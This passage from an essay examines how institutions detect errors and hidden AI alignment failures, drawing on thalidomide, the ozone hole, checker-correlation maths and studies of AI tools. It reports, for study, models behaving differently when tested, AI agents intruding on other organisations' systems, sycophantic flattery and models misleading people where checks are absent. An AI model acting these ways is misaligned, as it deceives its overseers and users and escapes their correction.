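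Another German investigator, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. The German manufacturer had given the impression that the drug was on sale across America, so Weicker reasoned that thalidomide would have caused deformities all over the country, and discounted the Cincinnati cases. Kelsey tells this story in the FDA reminiscences, and it shows that one false belief can mislead a competent specialist who has the right hypothesis.

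The FDA was badly informed too. It thought thirty or forty American doctors had the drug until April 1962, when Merrell supplied the full list of more than a thousand. Merrell had told some of them that approval was coming soon and that they needn't bother much with records. The agency found about 17 affected children in the United States, and Kelsey suspected it had missed others. Roughly half of the 17 children's mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Thousands of pregnant people in the country took thalidomide, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

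The thalidomide case supports the specialists argument up to a point. Kelsey kept the drug off the American market without the public's help, and public confusion about sleeping pills would not have stopped her. But she depended on a doctor willing to publish an awkward observation, a journal independent of the manufacturer, and colleagues with different skills. European patients had also been taking the drug since about 1957, and the harm they suffered revealed the danger to everyone else. If an AI provider releases a model worldwide on the same day, regulators get no such warning from abroad. A misaligned model might also behave differently when it is being tested, which thalidomide did not.

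Specialists also need somebody to give them power. Congress had argued over stronger drug laws for five or six years before the *Washington Post* told the public about Kelsey. Congress then passed them almost immediately and unanimously, requiring companies to send the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to report incidents but doesn't give regulators a power like Kelsey's to hold back a model when the evidence of safety is poor. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. So the public's state of mind affects whether experts are allowed to act on what they read in a file, even if it doesn't affect how well they read it.

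### Exaggerated fears and institutions that adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is approaching. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

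Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. No one would give another task to a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible". A very similar process goes wrong in Bostrom's story, where people trust the system with large matters because it has a good record on small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside their systems, AI can help to detect deception, and ordinary safeguards such as financial controls and computer security would limit the damage from any deception that went undetected.

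Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Hendrix notes that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, which suggests that an agent can gain access to systems without anyone deciding to trust it. But people discovered the intrusions, and none caused a catastrophe. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI need not resemble past technologies.

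Narayanan and Kapoor take today's epistemic harms seriously, though. Surprisingly, they list the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and decline of the free press among risks that become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They compare their emphasis to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, although they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence.

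They also rely on a healthy society to deal with what they fail to predict. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, setting up early warning systems and building more technical expertise in government. They say that reducing uncertainty about AI should not be left to experts. They warn against depending on a few models, because one flaw could then affect every application built on them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the access that safety research needs. Someone who believes that epistemic harm increases the risk of catastrophe could adopt nearly all of this.

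Governments may not build this resilience. On a slide from a talk, included in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan sounded less confident. They called government efforts on resilience "underwhelming" and had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They still prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, and point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. But they admit that adaptation can be painful. When computer worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down major shopping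 sites, and it took years of better software and faster repairs to restore the balance.

Sceptics of the alarm about misinformation come closer to saying that the harm itself is overstated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that generative AI would change less than people feared. False stories were already easy to produce, they said, and demand limits their spread. More convincing fakes add little, because a crude fake works on people already inclined to believe it. Tailoring messages to individuals usually has small effects.

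These are good reasons to doubt that a flood of AI-written falsehoods will by itself change what most people believe. But the argument depends partly on most people getting most of their news from fairly reliable outlets, which could change if people stopped trusting those outlets or chatbots replaced them. In earlier work with Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argued that getting people to accept more reliable information would do more good than getting them to reject more misinformation. If so, widespread distrust is the main worry. The misinformation research also barely covers deskilling, which can happen to someone whose AI system never tells them anything false.

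Earlier alarms about new media are another reason for caution. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published experiments in *Science* that many people took as proof that Google was weakening memory. In one, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of looking up the answers. That experiment failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 prominent social science experiments in 2018. They did not repeat the better-known experiment, in which people remembered facts less well if they expected a computer to save them. Benjamin Storm and a colleague later found that effect again, but only when people had reason to think the saving process was reliable. The failed replication is a reason not to trust a single striking study, but it leaves open whether people remember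 less when they have a dependable tool.

Society also adapts better to some kinds of harm than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When an unsafe car causes an accident, investigators can usually trace it to the fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. Even so, it took decades for people to hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of skill or independent judgement is much more like the harm from social media, because there is no accident to investigate.

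## The view that AI will make societies better at finding errors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt to AI about as fast as they adapted to earlier technologies. A more hopeful view is that AI will speed this up, because it can do much of the work of checking claims, tracing sources and looking for mistakes. Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for very rapid AI progress, has developed this view in detail. It calls the field "AI for epistemics", which means using AI to help people find out what is true.

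### Five tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools, and early versions of several could run on existing models. One would extend Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, to the whole internet. X shows a note if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI systems would write the notes and predict which ones readers would accept, so a correction could appear before a false story spread. Forethought estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

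Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading sentences as a person reads, for instance where an article misrepresents a study it cites. For someone who reads 600 sentences an hour, the tool might make five calls to a model per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). Those 3 million tokens an hour would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Forethought therefore expects the first users to be people such as journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff.

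Reliability tracking would score public figures and companies on whether their factual claims matched primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Provenance tracing would let readers follow any claim through its citations to the original data. "Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, and publish the scores. In a flip test, for example, a model judges the same dispute twice with the companies' names swapped, and a changed verdict reveals favouritism. A public sycophancy score might have exposed the GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release, since OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test.

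Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives. Where people rarely check claims, lying often benefits the liar, so more people lie. If checking became easy, a company that exaggerated the safety of its models would risk its reputation each time, and honesty would usually be the better policy. Forethought thinks such a society could more easily see which actions risk a catastrophe. Its main doubt is whether people would use tools for checking claims, since most wouldn't seek them out.

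### Why the order of arrival matters

Finnveden points out in *Project ideas* that AI might become able to cause problems before it becomes able to analyse them. If so, waiting for AI to help answer the hard questions about advanced AI could take too long, and somebody should speed up the analysis. Even an excellent forecasting tool would be of little use in deciding how to control a dangerous system if it arrived a year after governments had made that decision.

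Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that AI is taking over a growing share of research and development. Anyone with enough computing power, including people who want to mislead others, may soon be able to build strong tools quickly. Tools that people already trust will have an advantage over later ones, so the quality of early tools could matter for a long time.

Good tools also help people to recognise other good tools, so the feedback loop that worries Yang and colleagues can run towards improvement as well as decline. Forethought thinks either direction is possible and expects the early steps to have large effects. In the past, people who lost trust in their sources eventually found new ways to check claims, which limited the damage. But they adapted at human speed, and AI may change what people read and believe much faster.

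### Chatbots and expert opinion

Some writers think ordinary chatbots are already having a good effect. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls large language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media shifted it to the masses. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, similarly distinguishes media that make people's pictures of the world diverge from media that make them converge. Social media feeds show each user something different, while a chatbot gives roughly the same answer to anyone who asks it a factual question without much context. Competing chatbots also mostly agree because their makers train them on similar text.

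In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea using a dataset of tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society. He found that all the main chatbots steered conversations away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, steered towards the centre-right and the others towards the centre-left. In a passage reproduced by The Living Library, he adds that the moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew the user's politics, and that they almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, doubt that this will last, because free products funded by advertising make money by capturing attention.

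Even if chatbots keep agreeing with experts, this helps only when the experts are right. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* observes that chatbots' mistakes lean towards mainstream opinion, and that a shared picture of reality can be false. Matthews gives the example of the mid-1960s, when 90% of American televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three network newscasts, which kept within a narrow range of respectable opinion. CBS had fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later he could say the same things on air without trouble.

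Chatbots could quickly spread a warning about a misaligned system once most experts agreed on it. Before then, they might make the few people who had noticed the problem seem irrational. They would also be advising users about the companies that built them, which is one reason to want Forethought's flip tests.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best experimental evidence that conversation with AI can correct mistaken beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Earlier attempts to correct these beliefs usually had small effects, and many psychologists thought people held them for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model summarised the belief in a statement, and participants rated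 their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against their particular reasons, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the statement again. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time, and the control group made it possible to measure how much of the change came from this tendency.

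The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data. The original paper counted 2,190 believers and the corrected main analyses include 2,044, but the reduction is still about 20%. That would take someone from 80 on the scale to 64, so the conversations more often weaken a belief than remove it.

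Other experiments have found similar effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended it to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. These teams overlap with the original one, so a result from a separate European group is especially useful. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots succeeded "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

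To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, 333 of whom had the standard conversation. In other groups of 127 to 164 people, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, instructed the model to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect. It became much weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The researchers had planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed smaller differences.

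In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons also reduced belief in the conspiracy theory. The researchers conclude that facts account for most of the effect, and that a human with the same facts might do as well. Few people could have those facts ready, since participants can choose a theory about anything from vaccines to the moon landings.

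This suggests that many people with entrenched beliefs will still respond to evidence, which is encouraging for error correction. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and someone who distrusts AI or dislikes argument may never start such a conversation. The researchers also told the model to argue against the theory. A model told to defend it could offer selective or invented facts, and most users would have no quick way to check them. Finally, people had already collected the evidence against many popular conspiracy theories, but nobody has yet found a new alignment failure, so a chatbot may have no evidence of it to pass on.

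### Proofs that need no trust in their author

In mathematics and software, people can use some of an AI system's answers without trusting the system. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 and 97 work, whoever suggested them. Machine-checkable proofs extend this to much harder claims. The author writes the proof as a series of steps in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, rejecting the proof if any step doesn't. A proof that passes is as good from a misaligned AI as from any other author.

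In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written formal proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had found. Proofs like these used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

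People still have to trust the checker and read carefully what the proof proves. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list and proves that the output is always in order. A program that deletes the list would pass, since an empty list is in order. The statement being proved should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. One of Anthropic's examples shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault.

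Verified software could limit the damage from a misaligned agent by leaving it fewer bugs to exploit when it tries to get into other systems. It would do much less to show that an agent is misaligned. Verification requires a formal statement to prove, and nobody knows how to turn "this model does not flatter its users" into a formal statement about the billions of numbers that make up the model.

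### AI agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research shows how much depends on results being easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models that anyone can download. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

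All ten failures were measurable. An agent could try a method, check whether the score improved, and try again many more times than a person would have the patience for. With such agents and a good sycophancy test in April 2025, OpenAI might have found a better fix than restoring a version that also flattered people. But someone would first have had to decide that sycophancy was worth measuring. A low score is also weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic if the model can detect when it is being tested.

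No such score exists for deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this kind of judgement by having models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two of them scored near chance and one below it.

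The best model of August may have been lucky. It agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 out of 92, and someone flipping a coin would reach at least 55 about one time in 25. The results therefore don't establish that models are getting worse at this task. They give little sign of good research judgement in any of the models, even though AI agents do very well on research with a measurable goal. The experts' labels are also an imperfect standard. People match them only 77% of the time, so experts presumably disagree about many of the pairs, and a model that contradicted a label might sometimes be right. To find out, somebody would have to carry out both proposals.

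AI is improving error correction unevenly. It helps most where a proposed answer is easy to check, as with a proof, a bug or a measured fault. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and users can discard the bad ones. Where checking takes years or depends on contested judgement, training may reward answers that merely sound right. Catching an alignment failure involves both kinds of question. It is fairly easy to check whether a change makes a model less sycophantic. But before releasing a model, a company also needs some answer to whether it has a serious fault that none of the tests covers, and that is hard to check.

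Developers may be able to make more AI answers checkable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends that AI systems show which evidence they used, how much weight they gave to conflicting sources and what would prove their answers wrong. An investigator could then test an AI's explanation of a model's strange behaviour instead of taking it on trust. But this works only if AI systems describe their reasoning accurately, and current models sometimes give a plausible account that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer.

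### Misleading tools and misplaced trust

Forethought's two biggest worries follow from this problem. The first, which it calls epistemic misalignment, is that powerful tools could steer people away from the truth without anyone being able to detect it. A company might, for example, train a model to clarify difficult concepts and reward it when users find the result helpful. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying, so the training could unintentionally produce a very persuasive model instead of an accurate one. A power-seeking model could also give honest answers where people can check them and misleading answers where they can't. Using other AI systems to judge the answers doesn't remove the problem, because the judges' errors might compound.

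The other worry is trust lock-in, where a mediocre tool that arrives early could win so many users that better ones can't displace it, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a fact-checker that appears neutral. Responsible organisations have an advantage now because building a good fact-checker takes editorial judgement and expertise. As AI automates that work, computing power, which people who want to mislead can also buy, will matter more.

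In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are fairly optimistic that competition will favour honest models, because users will prefer them. Critics reply that users can't choose truthful tools if they can't judge what is true. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o supports the critics, because users liked the flattering version. A rival model could have won those users over by being more honest only if they had noticed that something was wrong.

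The reply is weaker for tools that build up a public track record. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can still find out which forecaster has been right more often, and Forethought thinks the same could work for AI forecasts of other events. Not everyone has to make the comparison. A few independent organisations could test AI tools for everybody else, just as most people benefit from weather satellites without looking at the data. But a good record of predicting elections a month ahead is weak evidence that a tool will be right about a question such as whether a new model is safe to release, where the correct answer may become known too late to be useful.

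Forethought wants tools with open methods and records that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It admits that it has no clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment, but it still favours getting early versions of some tools into use before they are very good. It argues that some tool will gain the advantage of being first, and that if the people most worried about lock-in hold back, someone less careful will probably build it.

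## Why independent minds catch more errors, and when they do not

The worry about homogenisation rests on an old idea, that people are better at finding one another's mistakes than their own. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't correct their errors by experience alone, because they also need discussion to interpret it. He wanted even false opinions to have defenders, since people forget the reasons for a belief that nobody challenges. Karl Popper applied the idea to science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and reaching the same results as real scientists, but didn't count this as science because Crusoe had nobody to check his results or correct his prejudices.

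The philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions for criticism to work in a community. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists them as established venues for criticism, public standards that critics and their targets share, sensitivity to criticism, and intellectual authority spread equally among qualified people. Mixed communities have an advantage because people who start from different assumptions can spot an assumption that everybody else takes for granted. OpenAI seems to have met only some of Longino's conditions before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, since staff reportedly had a venue for discussing sycophancy but the discussion didn't stop the launch.

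### How much another checker adds

Suppose two people check an AI system for failures. The first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and let r be the correlation between their scores. It is 0 if one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same failures. By definition, r is the amount by which the rate of joint misses exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

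share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A checker that misses 10% of failures will miss 100 out of 1,000. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate reduces the number that nobody catches to 10 if the two checkers' errors are independent, but only to 55 if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5.

An independent checker who missed half of all failures would leave 50. So someone with one good checker may do slightly better by adding a mediocre one with different weaknesses than another good one with similar weaknesses. But independence can't make up for checkers who miss too much. Two independent checkers who each miss 60% will together miss 36%, far more than one good checker misses alone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes the same point about computer programs, where a set of weak versions can be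 unreliable even if they fail fairly independently.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who worked from one specification without communicating. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

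Theorists of the time also found that checkers' errors can be correlated because some cases are hard for everyone, which has nothing to do with training. Suppose that 80% of failures are easy and each of two checkers misses 2.5% of those, while 20% are hard and each misses 40%. Each checker then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 3.25% of all failures get past both, more than three times the 1% that full independence would give. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, although neither checker has influenced the other.

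The remedy is to combine methods that tend to miss different errors. If the 20% of errors that are hard for one checker to catch are easy for the other, and vice versa, only about 0.4% get past both, fewer than if their misses were independent. A person who reads an AI agent's messages and a program that monitors which files the agent opens might come close to this.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes checkers that could not disagree on some questions. Two routes for processing a satellite catalogue used the same table of status codes, so comparing their results could never reveal a mistake in the table. A second pass over the data, made only because the results "felt thin", revealed the errors. The checks that worked used the source's own documentation of its data, such as the catalogue's page of definitions.

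With more than two checkers, it helps to ask how many independent ones they are worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. At a correlation of 0.1, the same ten are worth 5.3. (Kohli's own nine judges were AI models, worth about two.)

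The formula gives how much averaging reduces error, assuming that all pairs of checkers are about equally correlated and that their errors vary by similar amounts. It does not give the chance that everyone misses something, which pairwise correlations alone can't determine. Suppose ten checkers each miss 10% of failures. On a random half of all failures, they catch or miss each one together, and on the other half they act independently, so every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All ten miss 5% of failures. The formula counts them as 1.8 independent checkers, who would miss only about 1.5%. Two of the ten would miss 5.5%, so adding the other eight lowers the miss rate by only half a percentage point.

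Those remaining failures are a blind spot, a kind of error that every available checker misses. Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many researchers accept that no technique is certain to work and hope to be safe by combining several, a strategy known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai point out that combining techniques would add no protection if they all failed under exactly the same conditions.

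### What happened with the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley had fallen sharply in recent Octobers. They had measured it from the ground with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which detects ultraviolet light. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA's software had thrown away the low readings as errors, and nobody at the agency knew about the hole until the British paper appeared.

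The software did flag the readings as suspect. It calculated ozone from measurements of light using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of all the ozone overhead), and it could not reliably process values far below that range. Scientists also had no reason to expect such low values, because they thought chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

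But people at NASA did examine the flagged readings rather than discard them. Two of them, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), say in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the October 1983 data. Processing was running about nine months late, so this was not until June 1984. The team ruled out a fault in the satellite and compared its readings with those from the South Pole ground station, which they had always found reliable. The station had reported about 300 units, a normal value and roughly twice what the satellite showed.

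The South Pole readings gave the team an independent check, but it misled them because somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's measurements would have supported the satellite's, but Halley didn't send its data to the international archive that NASA was using. New South Pole readings in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and that December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out first.

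The two groups had nearly made contact much earlier. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets, while NASA's Goddard centre ran the satellite instruments. Staff at Wallops passed the letter to a colleague, and there is no record that it went any further. Bhartia and McPeters add that the letter would have settled little even if it had reached Goddard, which had not yet processed that month's data, and that satellites had measured values near 200 over Antarctica before. Shigeru Chubachi had also found unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station and reported it at a conference in 1984, where it attracted little notice.

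Both main defences of NASA come from people who work there. Gavin Schmidt, who had often told the popular version himself, wrote the other one, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Farman was less forgiving. In an oral history interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". The December 1984 abstract is good evidence against the strongest form of that charge, because it predates the *Nature* paper by five months.

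Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups, and thinks another group would soon have found the hole if Farman's had not. On this reading, the world had enough independent observers by 1984, but they lacked a way to find one another. Their independence was still valuable, because ground instruments and satellites go wrong for different reasons. Once both showed the same loss, a fault in either one could no longer plausibly explain it. A user, an outside evaluator and a provider who had each seen part of an alignment failure could be in the same position as Halley, Syowa and Goddard.

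### When less communication makes a group more reliable

Isolation may have delayed the ozone discovery, but in simulations the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007, sharing less made a group more likely to reach the truth. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors choosing between two drugs.

The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they think it might instead be 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates on the results and on those of any colleagues they are in contact with. A doctor who gives up on the new drug stops producing evidence about it, so if everybody gives up, the group is stuck with the worse treatment.

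The difference is so small that, in about 46% of trials with 1,000 patients, the new drug will cure fewer than 500 and look worse than the old one. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the new drug. If the doctors are instead connected in a ring, where each sees only two neighbours' results, some will probably keep using the new drug long enough to learn that it is better. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree but reach the right answer more often.

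Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with other numbers and found that the advantage exists only where learning is difficult. With ten doctors, it shrinks to less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time. It disappears at 52.5%, when the results from a batch of 1,000 patients are misleading only about 5% of the time. The advantage also shrinks when the group is larger or each batch contains more patients. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, full communication led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs. The ring led to it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full communication.

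They also doubt that withholding good data is the best way to avoid a hasty conclusion. A group could instead include some stubborn people who keep testing an unpopular idea, or require more evidence before anyone drops it. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, Zollman accepts that diversity matters little when problems are easy. Experiments give his original idea some support, since groups searching for good solutions sometimes do better when members see less of one another's work.

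Evidence from real science is harder to interpret. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that in biomedicine, claims from centralised research communities were much less likely to replicate, and attributes this to their experiments not being independent. But centralised communities may also differ in other ways, such as the questions they study.

Early signs of a hidden alignment failure are probably among the difficult cases. They may be rare and ambiguous, and only a few specialists study them. Those specialists could all drop a correct suspicion after the same reassuring test, then stop collecting the evidence that would have revived it. But providers have records of millions of conversations, and Zollman's effect disappears when data is plentiful. If outsiders had access to those records, the case for keeping researchers apart would be even weaker.

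Unlike the drugs in Zollman's model, AI systems change, sometimes overnight. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models a world in which the best choice can change. Communities did much better as close-knit islands with occasional contact between them than as a single network of close ties. Each island settles on one choice, but the islands can differ, so when the world changes, someone may already be using the option that is now best. If some hospitals used one AI model, some another and some none, doctors at one of them could notice that an updated model had started giving different advice.

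### Diversity against ability

It's also unclear how much skill is worth giving up for variety. Lu Hong and Scott Page used a simulation to study this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Each problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, where higher points are better solutions. Each problem solver follows a short list of step sizes, such as 4, 9 and 12. It checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 9 and 12, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher point. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

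Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Groups chosen at random reached an average height of 94.82 out of 100, while groups of the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random group did better in 97.6% of runs. The best individuals on any one ring tend to use the same few numbers (in one run, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists), so they get stuck in the same places.

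Hong and Page also offered a theorem, and Page later wrote that its conclusion was "true, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The mathematician Abigail Thompson thought the theorem did little more than restate its assumptions. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* illustrates this with six kinds of problem solver. The theorem assumes that each kind sometimes gets stuck, that all six together never do, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. If you pick fifty solvers at random, the group will almost certainly include all six kinds and so find the best solution. If you instead draw 10,000 at random and keep the best fifty, you get fifty copies of the best solver, which sometimes get stuck. The random group therefore does better, but real job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

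This objection is weaker when the checkers are AI systems, because a company really can run fifty copies of one model. The company can at least give them different instructions, which the copies in the theorem don't have.

Thompson also found that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the two results don't support each other. She argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, since groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random groups. But she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares lists position by position, so it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many different numbers as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones, which supports Hong and Page's explanation, though not their theorem.

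Grim and colleagues made the different objection that when heights are random, a solver that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. They argued that such a solver isn't an expert, because experts can solve new problems in their field. They therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Skill then carried over between problems, and past a moderate level of smoothness, groups of the best individuals did slightly better than diverse groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1). Diverse groups regained the lead when the solvers had a wider range of numbers to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

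This suggests overseeing AI with the best specialists for familiar kinds of fault, and adding people who work differently when looking for new kinds. Even this may overstate the value of diversity, because the solvers in these simulations can see at once whether a new point is higher, so a good suggestion from anyone moves the whole group. But an investigator who thinks a model is deceiving its developers has to persuade colleagues who may see an ordinary mistake in the same transcript.

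### One person to notice, many to respond

Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of noticing a particular alignment failure. If they all notice the same things, there is a 10% chance that all of them notice it and a 90% chance that nobody does. If they are independent, the chance that at least one notices rises to 65%, but the chance that a majority notice without being told is only about 0.015%. Greater independence therefore makes it more likely that somebody notices the failure, but also that whoever does is the only one.

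The others have reason to hesitate, because independence also increases false alarms. If each of the ten wrongly objects to 5% of harmless systems, 40% of harmless systems will draw at least one objection. A company that withdrew a model whenever anyone objected would withdraw many good ones. It needs a way to examine objections and reach a decision, which may take longer in a group with little in common.

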